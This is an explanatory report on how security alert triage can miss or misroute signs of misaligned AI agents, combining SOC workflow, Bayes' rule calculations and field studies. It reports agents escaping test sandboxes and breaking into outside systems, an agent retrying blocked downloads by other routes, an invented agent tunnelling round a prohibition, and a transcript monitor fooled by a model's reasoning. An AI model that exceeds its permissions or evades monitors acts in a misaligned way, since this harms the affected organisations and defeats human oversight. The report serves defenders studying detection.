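# Why security alert triage can miss or misroute signs of misaligned AI agents

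## How security alerts are sorted, and how an AI agent can set one off

Alert triage is the quick first sorting of warnings from an organisation's security tools. Staff close some alerts at once, investigate others, and escalate the rest to people with more expertise or authority. They work in the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches the organisation's systems for attacks and responds to alerts. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, lists triage, analysis and response first among a SOC's functions in its handbook *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022).

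SOCs developed to deal with human intruders and their malware. Many of the computers they watch now also run AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as a command line, a browser or an internal service. An agent can overstep the limits that its developers or users set, and the first sign may be an alert, which a busy analyst may close as harmless or handle as an ordinary break-in. The problem became practical in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models under test at the company got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

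### From detection rule to closed ticket

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an event as anything observable that happens on a computing asset, such as a login or a software update. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence, whatever its cause. An adverse event is an incident if it endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems without lawful authority, or if it violates or imminently threatens to violate the law, a security policy or an acceptable-use policy. Triage is mostly a matter of deciding which adverse events are incidents.

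Three kinds of monitoring feed the queue. Network monitoring records which machines connect to which addresses, and when. Host monitoring (or endpoint monitoring, when the host is somebody's laptop) records which programs start on a single computer, which program started each of them, and what files they touch. Identity monitoring records logins and the use of accounts, keys and permissions. *SANS 2025 SOC Survey Exposes Critical Gaps* (Al Bawaba, 2025) reports that 85% of SOC analysts surveyed by the training organisation SANS named endpoint alerts as their main trigger for a response. Coding agents also do their work on hosts, either laptops or servers.

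Engineers write detection rules in advance. A rule might fire when a program reads saved browser passwords, or when a server contacts an address that no machine in the company has contacted before. Most SOCs send the output of their tools to a central security information and event management (SIEM) system. The SIEM puts the records into a common format, links those that seem related and ranks the resulting alerts.

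The first analyst typically sees the name of the rule, a severity rating, a time, a machine, an account and perhaps the chain of programs behind the event. This is rarely enough information to make a decision. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, interviewed 21 practitioners from seven SOCs about how they tell real alerts from false alarms. The analysts described going back to the logs to find out whether the activity was still going on and which processes were running on the server. Many also follow a playbook, a written list of steps for each type of alert.

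If nothing is wrong, the alert may be either a false positive or a benign trigger. A false positive is an alert raised when the thing it is meant to detect is absent. For example, one interviewee had a customer who sold a piece of furniture apparently called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers often insert into web forms, so every sale set off an alert for a database attack. A benign trigger is an alert that correctly matched its rule, but on legitimate activity. For example, a machine may really be running an outdated version of Java, which the company has decided to accept.

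Analysts need local knowledge to tell a benign trigger from an attack, and their knowledge has gaps. One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues about a flood of ICMP traffic, the small messages that network devices use to test connections and report errors. The networking team sat next to the SOC but didn't know where the traffic came from. The source turned out to be a new security tool that somebody had installed on the network without telling either team.

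An alert that the first analyst cannot explain goes to a senior analyst or incident responder, who pulls records from other sources, looks for the same signs on other machines and tries to work out the order of events. If the findings meet the organisation's written criteria, the responder declares an incident, which starts a response plan. The team gives the incident a priority and a type (Nelson and colleagues offer data breach, ransomware, account takeover and denial of service as examples). It then contains the damage, removes whatever the intruder left behind, restores the systems and writes a closing report. Cutting off an intruder quickly limits the damage, but it also ends the chance to watch what the intruder was after. Some SOCs cannot cut off an intruder at all; an analyst at an outsourced provider told Alahmadi and colleagues that the team could notify customers but had no authority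 to shut down their communications.

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues reconstructed the timeline of a break-in at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois in November 2021. At 03:42 an attacker got into a database server through an account that had no password, without raising an alert. Two minutes later the attacker used the server to scan 250 outside machines, and the scan raised an alert. By 07:11, when an analyst recognised the attack and blocked access to the server, 1,101 alerts had accumulated. Around 08:10 the team confirmed that one of the attacker's downloads was malicious. At 18:00 that day it blocked outside access to similar databases, and on 23 December, six weeks later, it had a copy of the server ready for forensic study.

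Software now helps with parts of alert triage. SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), with 444 qualified responses, found AI or machine-learning tools in 79% of security operations centers, though only 36% had built them into a defined workflow.

### What an agent does, and how much of it a SOC can see

An agent works in a loop. The model reads a task and writes a command, other software runs the command and returns the result, and the model then chooses the next step. This can repeat hundreds of times in one run. The transcript records what the agent saw, reasoned and did during the run. Some developers use a transcript monitor, a model or rule that reads transcripts and flags suspicious behaviour.

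Misaligned behaviour means actions by an agent that go against what its developers or users intended or allowed. It does not require any intent to harm. An agent may work around a prohibition just because it prevents the agent from finishing a task.

The SOC's ordinary tools record an agent's commands, the account it used and the connections it made. They do not record the task it was given, the limits on that task, or the reasoning that led from the task to the action, which are what separate a forbidden action from a permitted one. Without that information, the agent's activity looks much like an intruder's.

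An AI agent needs an account or a key to do its job, so its logins succeed and look proper. Intruders' logins often do too. In the 20 years of incident reports that Yang and colleagues studied, the most common way in was a valid user's account, usually with stolen credentials. An agent's commands can also resemble an attacker's. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* covers seven days in June 2026 in which coding agents on customers' Windows machines triggered detection rules that the security company had written for human adversaries. Of the rule hits that led to a block, counted by machine, 56.2% concerned access to stored credentials and 28.8% the execution of suspicious programs. In one example, an agent used a popular browser automation add-on that decrypted the browser's saved secrets, which is what password thieves do. Sophos judged this almost certainly benign but thought the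 rule had fired correctly.

In another Sophos example, OpenAI's coding agent Codex tried to download the programming language Python with a Windows utility that attackers often misuse. Security software blocked the download. The agent tried several variations, which were also blocked, then switched to a second utility that attackers often misuse. It was downloading from Python's official site, so the aim was harmless. But analysts have traditionally treated trying one route after another as a sign of a live attacker at the keyboard rather than a simple script. Sophos is a vendor describing a single week of its own data, and its percentages break down the alerts that agents caused without showing how often agents cause them. Still, the examples are strong evidence that harmless agents and attackers can leave the same traces.

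Outbound connections are perhaps the hardest to interpret. Elastic, another security company, investigated a Mac on which Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code was the parent process for a chain of odd activity in July 2026. Command shells under the agent logged in to a web address belonging to a free tunnelling service, which gives a program on a private machine a public address without any change to the firewall. The shells also published a local application to the internet through a second service and installed a background job to keep the link alive after a restart. Several rules fired. The activity could have been a developer managing a private dashboard remotely with an agent's help, or something more serious, and Elastic's researchers could not tell which from the endpoint records. They advised analysts in that position to write down both explanations.

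### Five causes of one alert

The following case is invented but follows the outline of Elastic's. A software company leaves a coding agent running overnight on one of its servers. At 02:14 a rule fires because the server has opened a lasting, encrypted connection to a free tunnelling service that no machine in the company has used before. The analyst on duty can see the server's name, its account, the destination and the chain of programs that led to the connection, starting with the coding agent. The connection has at least five possible explanations.

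| Cause | What happened | Where the analyst could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Outside attacker | An intruder with a stolen key opened the tunnel to take data out | Login records, malware traces, other machines |
| Misconfiguration | An administrator's change sent routine traffic through the service by mistake | Change records, or the administrator |
| Hijacked agent | The agent read a file in which an attacker had planted instructions, and followed them | The transcript, and the file itself |
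| Agent doing what it was told | A developer asked for a tunnel to show a colleague an unfinished web page | The transcript, or the developer |
| Misaligned agent | The agent opened the tunnel to get round a block that it had no permission to get round | The transcript, read against the agent's task and limits |

The last three are agent-originated events, which are security events that an agent's own actions caused, whatever the reason. All three can produce identical network and host records. In a hijacking, scanners may also miss the planted text. Google Cloud describes a malicious settings file for the coding tool Cursor that security engines failed to detect for several days after it was first submitted to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many scanners. Such files are often syntactically correct, so a scanner that looks for known malicious patterns finds nothing to match.

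An incident can also have more than one cause. A misaligned agent may get out only because an administrator left a route open, and a responder who finds that route has found a genuine cause and may well stop looking. An obedient agent can also break company policy if the developer who gave the order had no right to give it, in which case the developer is at fault. Hijacking and misalignment are the easiest causes to confuse, because in both the agent does something its user never wanted. They need different remedies because the agent's aim comes from a different source. After a hijacking, responders have to shut out the attacker and address the model's tendency to follow instructions in files, whereas misaligned behaviour may involve no attacker.

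### Misses and misroutes

Suppose the agent on the server was misaligned. A developer had asked it to fix a failing test and forbidden it to make outside connections. The fix needed a file the server could not reach, so the agent opened a tunnel to fetch it. Triage can mishandle the resulting alert in two ways.

A miss is a real sign of misalignment that raises no alert, or whose alert is closed as harmless. In the invented case, the analyst sees a well-known coding agent at the top of the chain, remembers that developers often share unfinished pages through tunnels, and closes the alert at 02:20 as a benign trigger. The facts in the analyst's note are all true, but the analyst has not read the transcript, which is stored on another system and shows both the prohibition and how the agent got around it.

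A real sign of misalignment is misrouted when the people who act on it don't recognise what it shows about the model, or don't pass that on. In this case, the analyst escalates the alert, and a responder cuts the connection, replaces the server's keys, blocks the tunnelling service for the whole company and closes the ticket with the root cause "outbound rules too permissive". This is sound security work and makes the network safer. But the same model is still running on 200 other machines with the same tendency to work around prohibitions, and nobody who could change that has heard about it.

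Misroutes are probably harder to discover afterwards than misses, since the ticket records a success. Once a route is shut, the model's reasons hardly matter for that route. But an agent that reacts to a block as Codex did in the Sophos example will look for another route, which may not be blocked.

### Security teams and safety teams

The people who would want to read that transcript usually work outside the SOC, on a safety team, which is responsible for studying and correcting model behaviour. A company that builds models may have a safety team in the same building as its SOC, but a company that only buys them often has no such team and would have to ask the developer.

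Security and safety staff have different training and look at different records. Security staff learn how attackers work, how networks behave and how to preserve evidence. Safety staff learn how training shapes a model's behaviour, and can recognise, for instance, reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score by a route its trainers did not intend. A SOC has logs from every machine but often no access to transcripts, which can contain customers' data or unreleased research. Such restrictions already hamper ordinary triage. An analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues that in some classified settings the SOC never sees the diagrams of the network it is guarding. A safety team has the transcripts, test results and training history, but may never see a firewall log.

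Security responders can disconnect a machine, revoke a key or shut down a service if policy gives them the authority. Safety staff do not normally control the network, but they can examine whether the behaviour recurs, change a model's training or press for a delay to its release. OpenAI concluded in its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in that novel agent behaviour does not always fit the usual safety or security categories, and that recognising it can require alignment, safety, security and post-training specialists to work together.

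Standard guidance does not yet make that connection for the responder. Nelson and colleagues' guide defines an incident broadly enough to include an agent that violates a security policy, since the definition doesn't require a human culprit. But all seven of its examples of an incident begin with an attacker. The guide advises responders to notify human resources when an insider has acted maliciously, but doesn't specify whom to notify when the insider is a model.

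## Why rare events produce mostly false alarms

An analyst who closes a tunnelling alert as harmless will usually be right, because harmless tunnels far outnumber those opened by misaligned agents. Better detection rules change this less than one might expect, because even a very accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when the events it is meant to detect are rare enough. The proportion of false alarms can be calculated with a short formula.

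### Bayes' rule for alerts

Precision, the share of alerts that are real, depends on three quantities. The base rate (b) is the share of all events that are of the kind sought, before anyone considers an alert. Recall (r) is the share of real events that raise an alert. The false alarm rate (f) is the share of all other events that raise one. False alarms here include both false positives and benign triggers, since either can take up an analyst's time without leading to a real event. Bayes' rule, an eighteenth-century theorem about how evidence changes a probability, combines the three:

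precision = (b × r) ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

The numerator is the share of events that are real threats and raise an alert. The denominator is that share plus the share of events that are harmless but raise an alert.

Stefan Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), illustrated the rule with a medical test before applying it to computers. The test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, 100 are sick, and 99 of them test positive. But 9,999 of the 999,900 healthy people also test positive, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick. Most people guess far higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

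The false alarm rate is easy to confuse with the share of alerts that are false. This medical test has a false alarm rate of 1%, yet 99% of its positive results are false.

### A small site with two break-ins a day

Axelsson imagined a site with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. Its machines produce about 1,000,000 log records a day. The site has two intrusions a day, and each leaves traces in 10 records on average, a figure Axelsson took from an earlier study of break-ins. So 20 of the day's million records contain traces of an intrusion, a base rate of 2 in 100,000. One security officer, who probably has other duties, responds to all the alarms.

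With a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 and perfect recall, about 66% of alarms are real. With a more realistic recall of 70%, about 58% are real. If the false alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real, even with perfect recall. If each group of 10 records counts as one event, the site has 100,000 events a day, so a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 gives the officer about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones.

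The false alarm rate matters more than recall because recall has so little room to improve. Going from 70% to 100% recall raised precision by only eight percentage points, whereas a hundredfold cut in false alarms raised it from 2% to 66%. Bayes' rule makes the reason plainer when it is written with odds:

odds that an alert is real = odds before the alert × (r ÷ f)

At Axelsson's site, the odds before an alert are about 1 to 50,000. Recall (r) cannot exceed 1, so r ÷ f can be large enough to offset those odds only if the false alarm rate (f) is tiny. As a rule of thumb, for half of the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate must be about as low as the base rate.

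Axelsson doubted that a security officer would tolerate even half of the alarms being false. Nobody had tested this experimentally in computer security, but research on operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most would already have stopped trusting the device at that rate.

The absence of an alarm is uninformative for the same reason. A detector that never raised an alarm would classify 99.998% of the records at Axelsson's site correctly while missing every intrusion, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a detector finds rare events.

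Axelsson also compared the requirement with three published evaluations of real detectors. Several had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, so at his site between one in ten and one in a thousand of their alarms would be real. A few detectors came close to the target, including the best performer in a test that Lincoln Laboratory ran for the US defence research agency DARPA, but that test used simulated network traffic. In *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, Gates and Taylor (2006) list known faults in the laboratory's data, including too little variety and too few harmless oddities. Harmless oddities set off false alarms, so the detector would probably have done worse on a real network.

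Good test results can hide this problem. Researchers often plot a detector's recall against its false alarm rate in a ROC curve, which doesn't show the base rate. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, drew one for artificial data in which harmless events outnumbered the ones to be detected by 100 to one. The curve looked excellent, but precision was too low for many practical uses. They also checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common errors, including unsuitable performance measures, and found at least three in every paper.

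### The same calculation for agents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, in six of which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. This gives a base rate for agents of about one run in 23,500, roughly twice the base rate at Axelsson's site. Suppose a transcript monitor reads all of these runs and flags the suspicious ones.

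| False alarm rate | False flags | Precision with perfect recall | Precision with 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 1,410 | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | about 141 | 4% | 2% |
| 0.01% | about 14 | 30% | 18% |
| 0.001% | about 1.4 | 81% | 68% |

Even if a monitor wrongly flags only one harmless run in a hundred, a person who spends half an hour reading each flagged transcript would need about 700 hours, or more than four months of full-time work, to find the six affected runs. Half an hour may be too low an estimate, since the affected runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours each.

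Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its first scan had missed a set of transcripts and that it had since found a fourth incident among them, bringing the total to seven runs. The company then ran a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Anthropic's model Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

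If those seven runs were the only severe cases, about one in 1.3 million first-stage flags led to a severe case. The first stage can still be a good filter, because it was meant to find internet access, which is usually innocent, and to miss as little of it as possible. But for even half of the transcripts selected by the second stage to be severe cases, that stage must wrongly select fewer than one in a million harmless transcripts.

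Few organisations can review that many alerts, so most have to choose which to act on. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, an article in the INFORMS Journal on Computing, notes that acting on every signal is costly because so many are false, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" for responding to signals. Waiting can help if more evidence arrives in the meantime, but it may also give a misaligned agent time to do more damage.

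### Choosing between rival causes

Bayes' rule also applies when an analyst has decided that something is wrong and needs to find the cause. Suppose 90% of alerts like the one about the tunnel come from misconfigurations, 9% from outside attackers and 1% from agents. These figures are invented, but their ranking is plausible for a company that recently started using agents.

The analyst now learns that an agent was active on the server at the moment of the alert. If an agent caused the alert, the analyst would see this 90% of the time and miss it the other 10% because of gaps in the logs. If something else caused the alert, an agent would be active by coincidence only 1% of the time. To get the new probabilities, the analyst multiplies the starting probability of each cause by the chance of seeing this clue if that cause were the real one, then scales the results to add up to 100%.

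| Cause | Before the clue | Chance of the clue | Product | After the clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconfiguration | 90% | 1% | 0.90% | 48% |
| Outside attacker | 9% | 1% | 0.09% | 5% |
| Agent | 1% | 90% | 0.90% | 48% |

This one clue raises the agent from a remote possibility to being as likely as misconfiguration, but only if the analyst had already listed the agent as a possible cause. Suppose the ticket form offers just two causes, misconfiguration and outside attack. The clue is equally likely under both, so their odds stay at ten to one. An analyst using that form could record that an agent was active, reason correctly, and still misroute the ticket by concluding with 91% confidence that an administrator was to blame.

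How much a clue raises the probability that an agent caused the alert also depends on how often agents are active when nothing is wrong. On a server where coding agents run for half of the day, an agent would be active during 50% of unrelated alerts, and the same clue would raise that probability only from 1% to 1.8%. As companies use more agents, analysts will need more specific clues. A process record showing that the agent started the program that opened the tunnel is much stronger evidence than the agent's presence on the machine.

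Even that record does not show whether an agent was misaligned, hijacked, or doing what a developer asked. If nine in ten alerts from agents are of the last kind, the 48% for agents drops to about 5% for hijacking and misalignment together.

Misconfiguration is still a sensible first guess. In this example it is right nine times in ten before any other evidence arrives, and an analyst can often test it quickly by checking the change records. But stopping there is risky, because missing one of the other causes may do much more harm. If reading the relevant part of the transcript takes ten minutes and would show whether the agent was responsible, then at a 1% chance that it was, the reading is worthwhile if a miss would lead to more than 1,000 minutes of extra work. At a 48% chance, that threshold falls to about 21 minutes.

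The calculation also treats the causes as mutually exclusive, but they often aren't. In every incident Anthropic counted, a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet. A better calculation would compare "a misconfiguration and nothing else" with "a misconfiguration that an agent used", because an analyst can't tell which happened from the misconfiguration alone.

### What counts as an event

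All these results depend on what counts as one event. Axelsson treated ten log records as one event but admitted that this avoided the problem of choosing a unit, because different attacks and detectors need different units. Published results don't always make the unit clear. Gates and Taylor cite a detector with false alarm rates of 4% in one test and 14% in another, but could not tell whether the percentages referred to packets of data, whole sessions or something else.

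An agent monitor's false alarm rate depends heavily on whether it is measured per command or per run. Suppose a monitor checks every command and wrongly flags one harmless command in 1,000. If each run has 500 commands and the errors are independent, about 39% of harmless runs will contain at least one false flag. At that rate, about 55,500 of Anthropic's 141,006 runs would be falsely flagged. Recall would also be higher per run than per command, since a misaligned run gives the monitor many chances to catch it. But a vendor who quoted the 0.1% figure without saying it was per command would badly mislead a customer who reviews whole runs.

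People also disagree about what counts as an attack. Gates and Taylor dispute the common assumption that attacks are rare. On one arbitrarily chosen day at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 138 outside machines each scanned at least 25,000 of the laboratory's addresses. Together they made about 8 million connection attempts, more than twice the number of incoming connections that succeeded. If scans count as attacks, attacks are common, and a detector that flags scans can have high precision. But many organisations regard scans as a nuisance at most, so their analysts gain little from correct alerts about them.

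A similar choice affects counts of agent misbehaviour. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, cited unnamed sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The total included failed attempts to get round restrictions and some tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most of the incidents had no known harmful effect outside the companies. This count is far larger than Anthropic's seven runs, but it also covers a far wider category. A SOC has to decide whether failed attempts count before it can estimate how many of its alerts will be real. For a safety team they probably should count, since a model that tries and fails has shown the same tendency as one that succeeds.

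Gates and Taylor mainly criticized anomaly detection, which flags departures from a record of normal activity instead of matching known attacks. The method goes back to a 1987 paper by the computer scientist Dorothy Denning, who reasoned that exploiting a system involves using it abnormally. Gates and Taylor thought this might have held for a single computer in 1987 but not for modern networks. Intruders can disguise their activity as normal traffic, and much abnormal traffic has innocent causes. In 1990, for example, researchers traced the anomalies on a computer science department's network to a flood of broadcast messages, a faulty device, a new protocol and a graduate student's project.

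The objection also applies to agents, perhaps more strongly. An agent that misuses a valid account through ordinary commands may look normal, while a harmless agent that keeps retrying a blocked download looks abnormal. Normal activity also changes whenever a company adopts a new model or gives an agent new tools, so a detector trained on last month's records may flag the change itself.

Gates and Taylor suggested deciding first which malicious activities matter and then working out how to recognise them. They noted that the choice depends on local policy, since a military site may forbid file-sharing that a university allows. For agents, the activity that matters is often an action that breaks a limit on the task. Detecting such an action requires a record of the limit, which a SOC's ordinary tools do not keep.

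### Copies of the same model

In four of Anthropic's six runs, the same model attempted the same exercise and attacked the same company, so the evidence is closer to three separate incidents. The true rate is very uncertain with so few incidents. A standard 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, which is a rate between one in 230,000 runs and one in 16,000. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, precision could then be anywhere from 0.4% to 6%, so most flags would be false at either end of the range.

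The assumption that misaligned actions are rare can fail when the workload changes. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models and found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 runs. Of the 19 such actions it catalogued, 17 came from Anthropic's model Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. If those 43 were among the institute's 122, the other models together had one affected run in 79.

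If a monitor had perfect recall and a 1% false alarm rate, about 96% of its alerts on the 43 Mythos 5 runs would have been correct, compared with 0.4% on Anthropic's 141,006 runs. The institute's test was unusual because it deliberately gave agents internet access and ran the model without its usual cyber safeguards. But a security team that had learned from ordinary workloads to expect false alarms would have been wrong about nearly every alert from that test.

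Base rates can also change with each new model. Arp and colleagues warn that a detector's performance decays when the proportion of real events changes after it goes into use, a problem called label shift. They were describing changes in attackers' behaviour, but an update to an agent could have the same effect. When Anthropic built a simulated version of one of its incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. A company's base rate could therefore rise or fall sharply overnight when a supplier replaces one model with another.

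Copies of a model share tendencies, so what an analyst learns about one copy should change how they read alerts about the others. Once a company has confirmed that one copy got around a prohibition, a similar alert from another copy on a similar task deserves much more suspicion than the general base rate would suggest. A SOC that judges every ticket separately will not make that adjustment. Copies also share harmless habits. One odd but innocent way of downloading files can set off the same rule on 200 machines, and an analyst who has closed 199 of those alerts is unlikely to look hard at the last.

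Independence matters for detectors too. Suppose a company requires two monitors to agree before it flags a run, and each has a false alarm rate of 1%. If their mistakes are independent, the combined rate is 0.01%, and the 1,410 false flags in the table fall to about 14. If both monitors wrongly flag the same harmless behaviour, nearly all 1,410 remain. Monitors that make the same mistakes can also miss the same real events. When Anthropic tested a monitor on the transcript of Mythos 5's most serious incident, the monitor did not flag it because it accepted the model's argument that the environment was simulated. A second monitor that relied on the same written reasoning might well have accepted that argument too.

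## What field studies of security teams have found

SOCs rarely let outsiders see their alerts, so most of what researchers know about everyday triage comes from a handful of studies. Two are based on interviews, one on four years of alert logs, and one on an exercise in which analysts judged real alerts whose causes the researchers already knew.

### What analysts mean by a false positive

The figure in the title of Alahmadi and colleagues' paper, *99% False Positives*, is one interviewee's impression, not a measurement. The interviewee said that 99% of the team's alarms were false but that staff still had to look at them. Estimates varied widely in the paper's pre-interview survey of 20 people. One respondent said that one in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200.

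Fourteen of the 20 agreed that their tools often reported a security event when there had been none, but only six said intrusion detection systems were inadequate, and seven said they were not. The interviews suggest that opinion was split because much of what analysts called false positives turned out to be benign triggers. One incident responder, who thought most alarms were of this kind, said that legitimate activity "just manifests in the same way as particular malware would". A more accurate rule would not help with such an alert, because the analyst needs to know what the activity was for.

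For *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (2019), Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues interviewed eight analysts and ten managers from six industries, and 15 of the 18 did not consider false positives a major problem. (The paper's introduction says that none of the 18 did.) Two things may explain why this differs from the complaints that Alahmadi and colleagues heard. All of Kokulu and colleagues' interviewees adjusted their rules by hand when they met a false positive, so they were probably judging what was left after years of adjustment. They may also not have counted benign triggers as false positives.

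The most common complaint in those interviews was poor visibility. About 71% of the analysts and 60% of the managers said they lacked a full picture of the network and its devices. An analyst can therefore find false positives manageable and still close many alerts with incomplete knowledge.

Both studies recruited largely through personal or institutional contacts, and most of Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees worked for security firms, many of them in the UK. Both also rely on what people said about their work, which is a bigger weakness for studying missed threats. Neither team rechecked closed alerts to see whether they had really been harmless.

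### What one centre's alerts contained

Yang and colleagues obtained 115.6 million alerts that a network monitoring tool had raised at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications between 2018 and 2022. They and two of the centre's analysts classified by cause the 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 onwards.

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
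| Failed attack attempts | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Benign triggers | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

The top row covers only three attacks, and 1,101 of its alerts came from the database break-in of November 2021. Of the other two attacks, one produced 12 alerts and the other produced one, so the number of alerts is a poor guide to the number of attacks. The 0.01% figure is a minimum because the unknown group could contain attacks that the SOC missed.

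The figure for benign triggers includes about 2.6 million notices of logging failures unrelated to attacks. Without them, the share of benign triggers falls to about 38%. Another 2.7 million alerts came from outside firms working with the centre to test its defences, mostly during a scare over one software flaw in early 2022.

The attack that produced a single alert is perhaps the closest case in these data to a misaligned agent. Somebody was using an internal account to mine cryptocurrency on the centre's computers, which violated its policy but involved no break-in. The monitoring tool raised 24,921 alerts that day, and the SOC caught the activity because it had written a rule for cryptocurrency mining after an earlier case that network alerts had missed. A narrow rule can evidently catch misuse of a valid account, but only if somebody has seen that kind of misuse before.

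Yang and colleagues also compared the alerts with all 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022. Network alerts failed to reveal four of them, all involving a compromised user account. The account's owner noticed the problem in two cases, and other people or tools detected it in the other two. The monitoring tool worked best when an attacker did something conspicuous after getting in, such as scanning other machines. An agent that quietly misuses its own account would probably resemble the four missed attacks.

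An automatic blocking system handled 44.9% of the alerts without human involvement. That left about 13,800 a day for a SOC with nine members, or roughly 1,500 each if all nine had worked every day. Other SOCs face this burden too. The SANS Institute's vendor-sponsored *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) estimates that an organisation with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 full-time analysts to give each alert ten minutes. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) reports that the most common size for a fully staffed SOC is two to ten people.

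The centre runs an unusually open network, which researchers worldwide can log in to, so its mix of alerts may differ from a company's. Yang and colleagues also had no access to alerts from individual hosts, where coding agents leave most of their traces.

A correct, urgent alert can reach the right staff and still prompt no action. The best-known case is the theft of about 40 million card numbers from the American retailer Target in late 2013. The US Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) recounts that one security product raised urgent alerts each time the thieves installed or updated the program for sending the data out. A second product flagged the same server. The security team did not react, and it had not allowed the first product to delete such programs automatically. Target's executives testified that they learned of the breach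 from the Department of Justice on 12 December, about two weeks after the first alerts. The committee's majority staff relied on press reports and outside analyses, not on Target's own investigation. Five years later, Kokulu and colleagues described the reasons for the inaction as unknown.

### Where managers and analysts disagree

Kokulu and colleagues asked managers and analysts about many of the same problems. The two groups gave similar answers about most of them, with the largest differences on four.

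| Problem | Analysts who reported it | Managers who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little automation | 33% | 78% |
| Poor performance measures | 50% | 10% |
| Slow response | 20% | 50% |
| Tools that malfunction | 38% | 67% |

One person's answer moves these percentages by ten points or more, so only the largest gaps deserve much weight. Managers tended to see automation as the way to respond faster. One analyst objected that management cared more about automation than about the work itself, and that quality was suffering as a result.

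In the dispute over performance measures, an analyst called the number of events useless because it includes false positives and mainly helps a SOC look as if it is improving. The number of incidents handled was still the most common measure in SANS Institute's 2026 survey, for the tenth year running, and 70% of respondents reported it. A SOC adds one to that number whether it treats a misaligned agent correctly or as an ordinary break-in, although correct treatment takes more time. Some SOCs also judge analysts by how many tickets they close, which discourages anyone from spending ten minutes on a transcript.

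New kinds of attacks slowed down even confident teams. One manager told Kokulu and colleagues that the security operations center (SOC) was great with malware, phishing and other standard attacks, but "if it is new, we are having problems making sense out of it".

### Correct verdicts and poor explanations

Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, tested how analysts triage alarms when their answers can be checked. In April 2025 they ran an exercise with 12 full-time analysts from one SOC in the German-speaking part of Europe. They used six cases from the SOC's records, with 24 alarms and more than 30,000 logged events. The cases were a few weeks old, so that the analysts would not remember them but the network would still be the same.

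The analysts had 30 minutes, or about five minutes per case. They used their normal tools, including a database describing the role and owner of each machine, but could not talk to each other or use AI. For each case they had to decide whether the alarm was true or false and write down why. "False" covered benign triggers as well as errors. Three reviewers then judged whether each explanation showed that the writer understood the cause and whether another analyst would find it useful. An explanation for a wrong verdict never counted as correct.

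| Case | Right answer | Correct verdicts (of 12) | Correct explanations (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled scan for weaknesses | False alarm | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' outbound connections, permitted by a firewall rule | False alarm | 11 | 1 |
| Machine trying to contact a server that controls malware | True alarm | 9 | 5 |
| Windows checking its internet connection | False alarm | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated messages from an unstable Wi-Fi connection | False alarm | 9 | 3 |
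| Malicious script that security software quarantined | True alarm | 10 | 4 |

Of the 72 verdicts, 60 (83%) were correct, but only 22 of those came with a correct explanation. Another 35 came with a wrong or vague explanation, and three had none. The paper's headline figure of 39% for correct explanations excludes those three. The count of 22 is the paper's overall total; its case-by-case results add up to 23.

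The 83% score is less impressive than it sounds because four of the six cases were false alarms, so an analyst who called every case false would have scored 67%. On the two true alarms, the group gave 19 correct verdicts out of 24, missing the threat about a fifth of the time even though everyone knew it was a test.

The alert about developers' outbound connections is the closest of the six to one that a coding agent might set off. Eleven analysts correctly called it a false alarm, but only one could say why. Moosmann and colleagues think the others recognised something that felt normal, and some participants confirmed this.

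In the Windows case, the traffic went to a genuine Microsoft address, and the study scored "false alarm" as correct. But a footnote in the paper says the machine should never have sent such traffic, and calls the alarm a true one. If the footnote is right, nine analysts were marked correct for dismissing a real anomaly because its destination was familiar.

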